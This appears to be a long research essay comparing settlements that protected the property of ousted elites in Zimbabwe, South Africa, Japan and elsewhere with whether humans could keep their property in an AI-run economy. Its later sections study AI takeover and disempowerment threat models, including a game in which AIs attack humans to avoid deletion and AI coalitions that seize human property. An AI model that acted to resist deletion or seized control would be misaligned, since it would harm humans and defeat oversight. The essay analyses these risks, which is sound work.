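In 2020 Zimbabwe's government agreed to pay white farmers $3.5 billion for improvements to the land and nothing for the land itself. A year later, a state-linked mining company had transferred $1 million and the government was asking for more time, according to Rukuni's *Zimbabwe starts paying white farmers* (2021). By autumn 2026 the total paid was about $508 million, according to The Zimbabwean's *White Zimbabwean Farmers Reportedly Return 25 Years After Mugabe Seizures* (2026). A government spokesman gave a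 slightly higher figure in ABC Color's *Zimbabue pagó cerca de 521 millones de dólares a granjeros blancos* (2026).

The government has paid only $12.6 million of the $508 million in cash, which is 0.4 per cent of the agreed sum rather than the roughly 15 per cent that either figure suggests. The rest is in the government's own dollar bonds. The deputy finance minister told Bloomberg that the farmers had accepted the bonds freely, but after waiting a quarter of a century for payment they were not in a strong position to refuse.

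About 400 white farmers are working land again through joint ventures with the land's new Black holders, and another 400 never left but gave up part of their farms. Some of those who returned are the children of evicted owners, and a few of them farm land their parents once owned.

### South Africa: a guarantee with no end date

South Africa's white minority gave up power in 1994 with its army undefeated. Under apartheid, a system of racial segregation, it had denied Black people the vote and kept most of the farmland and large companies. F. W. de Klerk's National Party negotiated the terms with Nelson Mandela's African National Congress (ANC), which was almost certain to win a free election.

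Some of the terms were temporary. For five years, any party with at least 5 per cent of the seats could join the cabinet. Albertus and Menaldo add that whites received a veto in local government over policies that affected them, and that a "sunset clause" protected the mostly white soldiers, police and civil servants from replacement. They conclude that the National Party could effectively veto the design of the new institutions. This fits the interim constitution of 1993 better than the permanent one, which an elected assembly wrote in 1996. The ANC held about 63 per cent of the seats in that assembly, just short of the two-thirds it needed to act alone. The National Party left the cabinet in 1996, before the agreed five years of power-sharing had ended.

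The permanent safeguard is Section 25 of the constitution, which the preamble to South Africa's *Expropriation Act, 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. The state may expropriate property for a public purpose or in the public interest, which includes land reform. Compensation must be "just and equitable", and the owner must agree to the amount or a court must decide or approve it. Market value is only one factor, alongside how the owner acquired the property and any state subsidy for it. Section 25 also gives a right to restitution or other redress to people dispossessed under racial laws after 19 June 1913, the date of the Natives Land Act. Qumba (2025) explains in *Does the New Expropriation Act 13 of 2024 address Historical Inequalities* that the 1913 act gave legal form to a much older process of dispossession.

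The courts enforce this clause, and owners can still win under it. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal (2026) rejected an appeal by the city of Tshwane against orders cancelling its notice to expropriate part of a farm. In another case that year, the court confirmed that judges should start from market value and then ask whether the result is just and equitable. The clause is also hard to change. In December 2021 the ANC proposed an amendment to allow expropriation without compensation, but it won only 204 of the 267 votes it needed in the National Assembly.

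The ANC then tried an ordinary law, which needs only a simple majority. President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Expropriation Act on 22 December 2024, according to Ngcukaitobi (2025), in *Expropriation Act*, and the government published it on 24 January 2025. Most accounts date the signing to January. The Act states that it "may be just and equitable" to pay nothing for some land, including land that the owner has abandoned, land that the owner is holding unused until its price rises, and land worth no more than the state has spent on it.

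These categories hardly apply to the ordinary white-owned commercial farm. Suppose the state spent 5 million rand to buy and improve a farm for a Black family, and the farm is now worth 4 million. If the state then expropriated it, the family could receive nothing, while a neighbour who never had a subsidy would have a strong claim to compensation. One of the challengers objects in the Institute of Race Relations' *IRR Legal challenges Expropriation Act* (2026) that the law treats beneficiaries of land reform as second-class owners. But the list is open-ended, so a court could also approve zero compensation in other circumstances.

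The Act has not taken effect because the president has never set a starting date. The Western Cape High Court heard five days of argument on it in August 2026, and Hawker (2026), in *Unpacked*, notes that the challengers included the Democratic Alliance, a party in the president's coalition. AfriForum (2026), a group that campaigns mainly for Afrikaners, attacked the provisions on nil compensation and the rules that would let the state take property before the price was settled. By AfriForum's account, the president had already conceded that the rules on early taking are unconstitutional. His lawyers asked the court to correct the wording, according to eNCA's *Ramaphosa's lawyers suggest word changes from Expropriation Act* (2026). The government is preparing a separate land reform law, the Equitable Access to Land Bill, according to Daily Investor.

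More than thirty years after the transfer of power, white South Africans still own most of the farmland. They make up about 7 per cent of the population, but a 2017 government audit found that they held 72 per cent of individually owned farmland. The ANC originally planned to redistribute 30 per cent of white-owned farmland by 1999. Albertus and Menaldo report that Black South Africans earn on average a sixth of what whites earn, and that inequality is higher than at the end of apartheid. Part of the increase comes from the growth of a rich Black minority, which also has property to protect.

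### Cash, bonds and a legal guarantee

Cash protects the old owner from anything the new rulers do later, provided he can take it out of their reach. But somebody has to supply the cash, and a new government is usually poor. Irish landlords received it only because a much richer state was willing to lend the money to their tenants.

Paying in bonds costs the new rulers less at first and leaves the old owner dependent on them for the money. It can also give him a reason to want the new government to survive, as it did for the Japanese lords who used their bonds to found a bank. The bonds' value depends on their terms. Those that Zimbabwe began issuing to farmers in 2025 pay 2 per cent a year and mature in two to ten years. If investors want 10 per cent to lend to such a government, a ten-year bond with a face value of $100 is worth about $51, even if they expect the government to pay in full.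 The bonds given to French émigrés in 1825 were also worth less than their face value, but the discount was closer to a quarter.

A legal guarantee costs the new rulers nothing to grant, and while it lasts the owner keeps both the property and the income. Even a temporary guarantee is worth a lot. If a farm is worth 100 and earns 10 a year forever, and its owner discounts future income at 10 per cent, the first ten years of income are worth 61 today and the first twenty 85. A white farmer who stayed on his land from 1980 to 2000 therefore received most of what it had been worth to him at independence, while someone who bought the farm in 1998 lost nearly everything.

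### Outside enforcers and the cost of breaking a promise

Two explanations of why some promises last are that an outsider enforces them and that the new rulers would lose by breaking them.

Zimbabwe offers an unusually direct test of property guarantees agreed in advance, because some of the farms it seized belonged to foreigners whose governments had signed investment treaties with it. These owners could take their claims to international arbitrators, and Dutch farmers won an award that way in 2009. AllAfrica's *Zimbabwe Pays U.S.$40m in Compensation to BIPPA-Protected Former White Farmers* (2026) reports that the owners of 93 treaty-protected farms had received $40 million by August 2026, with $70.5 million still to come. They had therefore received 36 per cent of their compensation, while other farmers had received less than 1 per cent of theirs in cash. The treaties did not stop the seizures,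 and only 16 of the 93 farms had been paid for in full.

An outside body that can only issue rulings is of little use, as the regional tribunal's experience showed. Zimbabwe's creditors have more influence because the country needs them. Its payments to former white farmers are part of talks on its debts, and New Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe’s payments to former white farmers reach $508million* (2026) links them to the country's wish to borrow abroad again. But an outside enforcer is not essential, since Japan repaid its bonds without one and South Africa's guarantee relies on domestic courts.

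The second explanation fits more of the evidence. Japan's government needed lenders to trust it, and the country's new banks would have collapsed if the government had repudiated the bonds that backed them. South African leaders have reason to fear what seizures would do to investment, and many of them own a great deal themselves. In the 1980s Zimbabwe's government depended on white farmers for much of the country's food and export earnings, and it had no serious rival at elections.

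In 2000 Zimbabwe still depended on those exports, and its economy shrank by more than 40 per cent over the following decade, yet Mugabe stayed in office until 2017. A promise is therefore safe only if breaking it would hurt the people who make the decision, and they may care more about the next election than about the country's income. This argument becomes circular if we assume that any government that kept its word must have had something to lose. Zimbabwe is a useful case because an observer in 1999 could have seen both the economic damage that seizing farms would cause, which was a reason for restraint, and the ruling party's growing fear of defeat, which was a reason for seizure.

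### Peace, at whose expense?

Defenders of these guarantees argue that without them the old elite would have gone on fighting. The argument is strongest for South Africa, where the outgoing government controlled an army that could have prolonged the conflict for years and white civil servants could have brought the state to a halt. In Rhodesia the whites were already losing, so the settlement probably did more to shorten the war than to change its outcome. The argument does not apply to Japan, where the government imposed the terms and the largest samurai revolt came afterwards.

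Critics reply that these settlements put the burden of peace on people who had already been robbed. Poplak argues in *Why the very DNA of most modern democracies is authoritarian in nature* that South Africa's property clause left wealth with the apartheid elite, to redistribute as it saw fit, and that the resulting frustration feeds populist attacks on the constitution. Zimbabwe's government planned in 1982 to resettle 162,000 families, but had resettled only about a third of that number when the Lancaster House clause expired. Mugabe could still use the unmet demand for land in 2000.

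Land reform faced other obstacles besides the clauses, and perhaps bigger ones. Zimbabwe's government was free to buy any farm after 1990, but it resettled families more slowly than before and leased some of the land it acquired to officials. In South Africa, a panel under the former president Kgalema Motlanthe reported in 2017 that land reform received less than 0.4 per cent of the national budget. The panel blamed corruption and a lack of political will more than the constitution, which has never required the state to pay full market value. Both governments could have done much more for the landless while keeping their promises to the owners.

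Ireland avoided most of this conflict because its settlement both gave the land to the people who farmed it and paid the owners. But labourers and farmers with tiny holdings gained little, and from 1906 some drove cattle off large grazing farms to demand a share. In Japan, the interest on the samurai's bonds came largely from a land tax on peasants, who had no say in the bargain. They rioted against the tax in late 1876, and the government cut it from 3 to 2.5 per cent of the land's value in January 1877, a few weeks before Saigō's army marched.

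## Humans as owners in an economy run by AI

The old elites in the cases so far all had to worry that someone would take their property. A transfer of power to AI might be more orderly. Suppose AI systems gradually come to do most of the work and everybody obeys the law. Wages would shrink or disappear, and most income would go to the owners of capital, meaning the land, buildings, machines and software that produce goods and services. Humans own all of this today, so they might live as rentiers, off income from their property. It is less clear that they would keep their share of the wealth, or the influence that comes with it.

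### Millidge's comparison with the landed class

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares humans who own capital in an economy run by AI to aristocrats in the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats began the period with most of the capital and control of politics, and the new factories and railways needed huge investments. If owning capital were enough to keep power, they should have kept it. Yet within one or two centuries they were at best a minor force, even in countries that had no revolution.

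Millidge's first explanation is that the form of capital changed. Capital had mostly been farmland, which earned a steady return. Factories were riskier but earned more and could expand much faster, so industrialists who started with little overtook the landowners. AI may create new kinds of property, such as computing power or the AI systems themselves, that are far more productive than most of what people own now.

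Owners could try to buy a little of everything, as an index fund does with large listed companies. Millidge thinks this fails in an economic revolution because most of the growth comes from new firms that outsiders cannot easily buy into. Many of these firms also need little outside money because their founders reinvest the profits, so the founders keep most of the ownership.

Some of the gains also go to whoever understands the new economy better. In a hypothetical example, a landlord lets a riverside field to a farmer for 100 a year, which is nearly all the farmer can pay. A mill-owner could make 1,000 a year from the same site. The landlord knows about wheat but not spinning, so he is satisfied with a rent of 200, and the mill-owner keeps the other 800. Human owners would know even less than the landlord does about what their property was worth to an AI firm.

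Millidge argues that even a 1 per cent leak in each round of growth would eventually dilute the original owners to almost nothing. That is true in the very long run, but how quickly it happens depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose the economy doubles in each round and humans reinvest everything they earn. If 1 per cent of their gains leaks to AIs, they still own 95 per cent of all wealth after ten rounds, and their share falls to about half only after 138 doublings. If half of their gains leak, they own less than 6 per cent after ten rounds, though they are 58 times richer than at the start. Millidge thinks existing owners today probably capture less than half of new value, which is close to the second case, except that the rest now goes to other humans rather than to AIs.

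Owners may also lose control of firms they still own. Shareholders with stakes in hundreds of companies know little about any of them, and managers make most decisions. If the managers were AIs that worked faster than humans in markets humans did not understand, human ownership could become a formality.

Millidge still expects most people to live better than they do now, at least for many decades. To keep humans in charge, he would prevent AI systems from becoming able to copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs without human direction.

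### Barnett on the aristocrats who prospered

Matthew Barnett's *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025) uses the same comparison but draws a more reassuring conclusion. The aristocracy declined as a class, but many of its members prospered by investing in industry. Even those who didn't invest were often no worse off, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

Barnett therefore separates peaceful from violent disempowerment. In the first, humans' share of wealth, prestige and decision-making falls, perhaps to a very low level, but they keep their rights and cooperate with AIs. It would not be peaceful if AIs stole humanity's wealth or heated the atmosphere until nobody could survive. Barnett considers peaceful disempowerment morally acceptable because he thinks any sophisticated mind, biological or not, deserves freedom and a share in shaping the future.

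He and Millidge largely agree about what would happen to humans' absolute and relative wealth, but they disagree about how much it would matter if humans became richer while losing control of the future.

British peers went through something like this. Their average estate has regained most of its early twentieth-century value but has shrunk greatly relative to output per person. Paris is better evidence for Millidge's explanation, because nobles there lost most of their share of the largest estates in the later nineteenth century without confiscation.

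The timing in Britain fits his argument poorly. Landowners still dominated Parliament in the 1870s, a century after the first cotton mills, and their worst losses came with the wars and taxes after 1914. Peers' wealth also roughly kept pace with that of other very rich people. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that old owners cannot buy into a new economy, even allowing for the businessmen who joined the peerage.

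Barnett's account leaves out the many nobles in Britain and Sweden who did not stay rich. Becoming relatively poorer can also make people absolutely poorer if they need something scarce. Aristocrats benefited from cheaper food and clothing, but they had to pay more for servants once factories and offices offered better wages, and many could no longer afford to run a large house. In an economy run by AI, the scarce goods could be necessities. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, warn that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If a person's income rose tenfold while the prices of food and energy rose twentyfold, they could buy half as much of either.

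### Whether AIs could become owners

Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who replied to Barnett's post, thinks the comparison fails at an earlier step. Aristocrats' share of wealth fell because other people earned wages and saved some of them. In an AI economy, humans would start with everything, and an AI could accumulate wealth only if it earned more than it cost to run. Finnveden doubts that it would, because most people would rather use an AI that works for them than pay one that has its own goals. Even if nobody could build obedient AIs, developers could make so many copies with such varied motives that some would work for their running costs alone.

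Barnett answered that people freed from slavery usually owned nothing and still gained some independence by working for wages. He also thinks the first AIs allowed to sell their labour could earn well for a time, because capital is abundant today and labour is scarce. Regulation might keep their pay high for longer by making new AIs expensive to create.

The example of emancipation supports Finnveden's argument at least as well as Barnett's. In the American South, freed people worked for low wages for generations, while the former slaveholders kept most of the land. An AI worker that can be copied at will would have even less bargaining power.

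*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) explains that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services and does not let them own or transfer assets. Whatever an AI earns therefore belongs to a person or a company. But the paper warns that managing someone's property can turn into owning it in practice. Barnett gives the example of an AI that serves a billionaire and, after he dies, keeps pursuing what it thinks he wanted. His heirs might own the fortune on paper while the AI decides how to use it.

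Millidge's argument about leaks also depends on the people who understand the new economy working for themselves. The mill-owner had no reason to tell the landlord what the site was worth, but an aligned AI, one that reliably pursues its owner's goals, would tell a landlord who owned it. A reader who replied to Millidge imagined an Industrial Revolution in which aristocrats who owned a given share of the capital could also count on the same share of industrialists and workers to enrich them. Aristocrats never had staff that loyal, and if they had, their families might still own most of the economy.

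This objection is serious, but it depends on developers aligning AIs well enough that owners can trust them with decisions the owners cannot check. If alignment only partly succeeds, some of the leak Millidge describes returns.

Alignment also does not protect human owners from one another. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* describes how some nobles could make the kingdom's laws and finances so complicated that they could ruin other nobles through due process, a danger quite different from the confiscations of the 1790s. An owner with the best AI lawyers might similarly ruin an owner with worse ones.

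### Most humans own very little

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect that the owners will still be human, but that there will be few of them. In the past, they argue, extra equipment was of little use without extra workers to operate it. When the rich accumulated more equipment, the return on it therefore fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Once robots and AI can replace workers, extra equipment will be useful without extra workers, and the share of income that goes to capital could approach 100 per cent.

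The distribution of capital would then determine who is rich. Trammell and Patel give 2023 figures for American households' ownership of shares in listed companies. The last column compares the average household in each group with the national average.

| Households, by wealth | Share of all stock | Average holding, relative to the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 times |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times |
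| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 times |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 0.02 times |

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which would contribute little to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel point out that a cheap house does not help to make robots or generate power, and that very rich people will not want to buy it.

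The comparison with aristocrats therefore fits only a small minority of humans. Most people live on wages, or on support from relatives or the state. If AI took over their work, they would be more like the labourers on a great estate than the family that owned it.

Trammell and Patel expect the wealth gap to widen without redistribution, because the rich save more of their income and can invest in private firms that are closed to ordinary savers. These firms held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. People who start with little still make fortunes by founding companies, but this would stop once the entrepreneurs were AIs that somebody already owned. Nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the start, saved the most and invested for the long run, or to their heirs.

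L Rudolf L reaches a similar conclusion in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) by considering what money can buy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Talent is currently hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, but SpaceX became far more successful, which L Rudolf L attributes to its intense culture and exceptional people. Once the best researcher is an AI, anyone with enough money can run copies of it, and a brilliant newcomer with no capital has nothing special to offer.

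If that is right, the owners of capital should hold their position better than the aristocracy did. Industrialists overtook aristocrats partly because they had rare skills, but in this future owners could buy those skills. A researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* disagrees in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. He cites Millidge's arguments and expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. Owners of ordinary skill face an uncertain future under both forecasts, but the first assumes that AI remains property, while the second assumes that it becomes a rival owner.

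In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to L Rudolf L, Scott Alexander lists several reasons why inequality might not become permanent. The one he finds fairly likely is that voters will tax great fortunes once the economy no longer needs rich people to run it. Large families could also divide a fortune. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild gets a sixteenth. Alexander doubts that this will change much, because some of the rich will not divide their wealth. Division matters even less at the growth rates in these scenarios, since if wealth doubled every year, each grandchild's share would match the original fortune in four years.

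The economist Brian Albrecht argues in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that workers' share of income falls to zero only under extreme conditions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or the return on new capital must stay above a minimum for ever, however much capital there is. That minimum has to cover both the value that equipment loses each year and the reward savers want for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year, mainly because better hardware replaces it, and savers want another 3 per cent, new machines must always earn at least 33 per cent a year. Otherwise the capital stock stops growing, and capital's share of income might settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

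If wages were still 20 or 30 per cent of a much larger income, people without capital would be far better off, but the owners' position would not change very much. The high rate of obsolescence should worry owners, because someone who bought AI chips and reinvested nothing would have less than 3 per cent of the chips' value left after ten years. Farmland gave the aristocracy an income for centuries with far less pressure to keep choosing new investments.

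### Taxing the owners

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steep, progressive global tax on capital. Rich owners could otherwise move their investments to countries with lower taxes, and robot factories would be easier to move than factories that need skilled workers. A tax on consumption could also make living standards more equal, but it would leave ownership concentrated.

Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying much of a capital tax. If savers insist on 5 per cent after tax and the government takes half the return, an investment must earn 10 per cent before tax to attract them. Firms then build fewer machines, each worker produces less, and wages fall. Coordination between countries does not fully solve this, since people can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of saving it. The objection matters most while AI is still replacing workers. Once wages have almost disappeared,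 the tax can't reduce them much further, though it would still slow the growth that pays for redistribution.

The form of redistribution matters too. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, with giving people capital of their own. The two can produce the same after-tax incomes, but only if the government keeps raising the basic income in line with total capital income. Owners would have a reason to lobby against those increases. If the basic income grew more slowly than capital income, it would shrink relative to capital income without anyone cutting it.

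### Wealth without influence

Even people with a secure income might have little say in how the economy or the state works. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served human interests reasonably well partly because they needed humans. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose these reasons to serve human interests, even if no AI plans a takeover.

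In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, humans keep a high standard of living through capital ownership or government payments, but AI systems control a growing share of resources and make more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, humans struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while humans lose power. This is a large assumption, since most people might be losing their jobs during that period.

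Redistribution could make people more dependent on the government. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. The comparison is reasonable but not decisive, since Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy. L Rudolf L's best case for the future is a richer and more unequal Norway. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still depends on human workers, police and soldiers.

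Trammell and Patel suggest that people no longer needed for production could still have bargaining power if they could do enough damage. The *Gradual Disempowerment* researcher who commented on their essay finds this unconvincing, because weapons that kill people do little harm to a state that runs on machines. Such a state might also see a large human population as a danger. An old elite's property became less secure when the elite became too dangerous to tolerate, and the same could be true of humans in general.

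Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, are less pessimistic about payments to people who do not work. Rich countries already support the elderly, the disabled and the very poor, and such arrangements could continue. This shows that a state can support people whose labour it does not need, but voters today have a special reason to pay for pensions, because most expect to grow old. The owners of an AI economy would not expect to become poor in the way that voters expect to grow old.

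For people who want a stronger guarantee, Trammell and Ho rank the alternatives by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives citizens almost no control beyond their vote. A state investment fund lets the government act as a shareholder on their behalf, and the fund continues to receive dividends if a company moves abroad. Giving each citizen shares removes the government as the intermediary, although Millidge's doubts about how much shareholders control would still apply. Citizens would have the most control if each person owned some valuable machinery and a switch that could turn it off, because they could then stop production much as workers do in a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous if governments did it badly.

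## Whether more powerful AI would have reason to respect human property

Humans would still own something if lawful competition shrank their share of the economy, but AI systems strong enough to ignore the law could take that too. Writers on AI describe this commitment problem in two ways. Some treat humans as the ruling class, which can offer AIs rights in the hope of averting a revolt. Others treat humans as the side that concedes and must then rely on a promise that stronger AIs could later break. An argument that works under the first description may therefore fail once humans are no longer in charge.

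### Rights for AIs while humans are in charge

Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property, and the developer may delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this gives both sides a reason to strike first, because a company will want to replace an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI can pursue its goals only by preventing this. They model the conflict as a game in which each side either leaves the other alone or attacks by trying to disempower it permanently.

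| | AIs attack | AIs do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans do not attack** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they could have had if neither attacked. The threat of legal punishment would not deter the AIs, because they already expect deletion.

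Humans could promise not to delete AIs but keep them at work. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys then gets 1,500 instead of 0, more than the 1,000 it would get from a fight, and humans still get 3,500. But the arrangement is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AIs the 1,000 they need without falling below the 3,000 they would get by leaving them alone. Humans also lose whatever the AIs gain from the promise, so they would be tempted to withdraw it, especially if they expected the AIs to grow stronger.

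Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would remain to enforce it after a successful attack. Small trades, such as a vaccine design in return for computing time, are easier to enforce. If each trade earns each side 3, then after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

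This calculation gives future trades the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean more trades, but discounting can defeat the argument. If a player values each trade at 99.9 per cent of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. Trading beats attacking only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per trade, which is about 20 per cent a year for partners who trade every day but only 3 per cent for those who trade once a week.

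Conflict is also a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights while AIs are still weak, because humans would then be giving up something valuable and the AIs would have reason to believe them. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs freely copy or improve themselves, or hide what they are doing, since any of these could suddenly shift the balance of power.

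They accept that none of this would restrain an AI that could defeat humanity at little cost and had no use for human work.

### When the threat never passes

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite gives up power because the poor can threaten it only occasionally, and payments to them would stop in the safe years. AIs, however, might be able to revolt in any year. If the yearly chance of a feasible revolt, q, is 1, there are no safe years, and the highest transfers are worth as much to the poor as democracy. In the earlier example, that value was 13, compared with 12 for a revolution. A human promise to pay AIs would then be credible without humans giving up political power.

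This inference applies a model of rich and poor people to AI, which the original work did not do. It also assumes that the AIs would survive a broken promise. The poor in the model can still revolt if the elite stops paying, but a successful human attack in Salib and Goldstein's game leaves the AIs unable to respond.

Nothing in the model makes a promise by the AIs credible. The poor in it make no promises and refrain from revolution only because it would destroy much of the country's capital. In the earlier example, a revolution left 48 per cent of the capital intact. If it left more than 52 per cent, it would be worth more than 13, and democracy with a 30 per cent tax ceiling would no longer prevent it. If it left more than 80 per cent, even dividing all income equally would not prevent it. AIs that could take over without doing much damage would be in this position, and humans could offer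 them nothing better than what the AIs could take.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows that humans could lose heavily without any fighting. A bargain guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, which may be much less than it had before they began. Suppose that an AI does not care about humans at all. They can stay as well off as they were before AI only if

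x < 1 − θ + γ

where x is the share of all resources they need for that, θ is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without them, and γ is the damage they could do if talks failed, as a fraction of the same output.

If AI made resources ten times more productive in human hands, humans would need a tenth of them. An AI that could produce 80 per cent of its output alone would gain the other 20 per cent from human cooperation, so it could give humans their tenth and still benefit. If it could produce 95 per cent alone, it would give up no more than 5 per cent for cooperation, and to secure their tenth humans would have to be able to destroy more than another 5 per cent. Economic growth lowers the share that humans need, but it does not give an indifferent AI a reason to leave them that share.

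### Why AIs might fear being next

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about what AIs value and more about whether they share a legal system with humans. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and mainly needs the residents to respect property. Hanson expects robots to respect human property if the law that protects it is the same law they use to keep the peace among themselves. In a later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, he proposes strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, so that later generations would hesitate to break them for fear of undermining contracts in general.

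British history gives this some support. Peers lost the safeguards that only they had, such as their veto in the House of Lords, but could still use trusts and lifetime gifts, which other rich people also wanted. However, a law that applies to everyone can harm mainly one group. A reader of Hanson's later post suggested that, without breaking a contract, AIs could wipe out old fortunes through hyperinflation or vote to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal.

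Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), develops the argument furthest. He wants AIs to own property so that they have something to lose, and his argument, unlike Salib and Goldstein's, does not require humans to have anything to sell. He argues that if a group of AIs robbed humans, every AI would have to worry that it might be next. Even an AI that kept its own property would have little to buy with it, because others would stop working and investing. Assadi also thinks that companies would put more effort into alignment if AIs could keep their wages, since a company could then recover its training costs only from an AI that wanted to pay them back.

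One of Assadi's examples is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because taking it would make Americans stop trusting property rights, which would ruin the economy. His historical example is War Communism, under which the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade between 1918 and 1921. The economy collapsed, and Lenin soon retreated from these policies.

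War Communism is weak evidence about AIs and humans, even setting aside the civil war, because the Bolsheviks attacked almost everyone's property, including that of the peasants who fed the country. An AI coalition could take property from humans alone and protect everyone else's. Taiwan and South Korea came closer to this around 1950, when they took much of their farmland from landlords for less than it was worth. Other owners kept investing, and both economies later grew very fast. The French state confiscated the émigrés' land, and the people who bought it kept it for generations.

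Zimbabwe's farm seizures did enormous economic damage, as Assadi would predict, but the prospect of that damage did not stop the government. Other owners' fear of being next seems to protect a group best when those owners cannot tell where the seizures would end. If the federal government took everything in Alaska, a Texan would have good reason to worry. An AI might have less to fear from a rule that allowed seizures only from humans.

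### One dominant AI, or many that act together

Assadi considers this possibility and two other arrangements that AIs might prefer to the existing one. A single superintelligent AI might own everything, or AIs that cooperate unusually well might recognize only one another's property.

He concedes that a single dominant AI would have no reason to preserve property rights, because no other powerful agent would be left to learn from what it did to humans. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful about this case. He imagines an AI that wants the zinc people own. If it seizes everything, people lose their reason to produce more, so a patient AI may prefer to tax them. Let S be what it gets by seizing everything this year, s what it gets in each later year after a seizure, T the yearly yield of a tax, and δ the weight it puts on next year's income relative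 to this year's. The AI taxes if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose seizing human property yields 100 this year and 10 a year afterwards, while taxing it yields 30 every year. The AI chooses the tax if its discount factor, δ, is at least 0.78. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be this patient, and he warns that training AIs to care only about the near future could backfire.

But Thompson's tax is a milder form of theft, since humans get nothing for it. The argument also depends on humans working. If people lived on income from automated factories, an AI could seize the factories and keep them running without reducing its later income. The people who most resemble aristocrats, because they live off what they own, would therefore have the least protection.

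If there are many AIs, they would have to cooperate to take over. Assadi doubts that intelligence alone would make this easy, because two clever parties can still hide information and break promises. AIs might jointly build another AI, which he calls a treaty bot, to enforce their agreements, but one party could hide a back door in it. He also points out that Amazon is vastly better organized than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet the man is safe. However, both live under a government that is stronger than either, which makes the example less reassuring.

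To exclude humans, AIs would only have to agree on a rule, not cooperate perfectly, and a simple rule is easier to agree on. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that better tools for cooperation between AI agents could harm those outside the coalition, including humans who are less able to use the tools. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the ability to make credible commitments also makes extortion easier.

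Assadi argues that a division between AIs and humans need not lead to conflict, since the world has many natural dividing lines and most of them never lead to war. If AIs entered the economy gradually, he would expect mixed groups of humans and AIs to compete with one another. Denying AIs rights would sharpen the division, and he notes that slave revolts have ended in massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804.

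In Assadi's reading of colonial history, conquerors rarely took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948. The clearest case he knows of total expropriation that served the conquerors' interests is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where British settlers met a society with far simpler technology and no authorities to negotiate with. He considers the expulsion of the Cherokees from their land in the United States a mistake, because other tribes then distrusted American offers. But the expulsion did not make white settlers doubt their own titles, and Assadi's argument requires that kind of doubt.

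AIs have a better reason to worry if they expect newer models to overtake them, because they may one day have to live on their savings. Assadi discusses this prospect in an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Such AIs would want a rule that protects owners who can no longer compete. That rule could cover humans, but AIs could also write one that covers only retired AIs.

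### Which of the old safeguards could still work

Former elites often protected their wealth by moving it abroad. Humans could do something similar only if several independent AI powers existed. Thompson shows that an AI with equally strong rivals would have a reason to take less, because people could move some of their production to a rival. This protection fails if the AIs collude, and it does little for owners of land and power stations, which cannot be moved.

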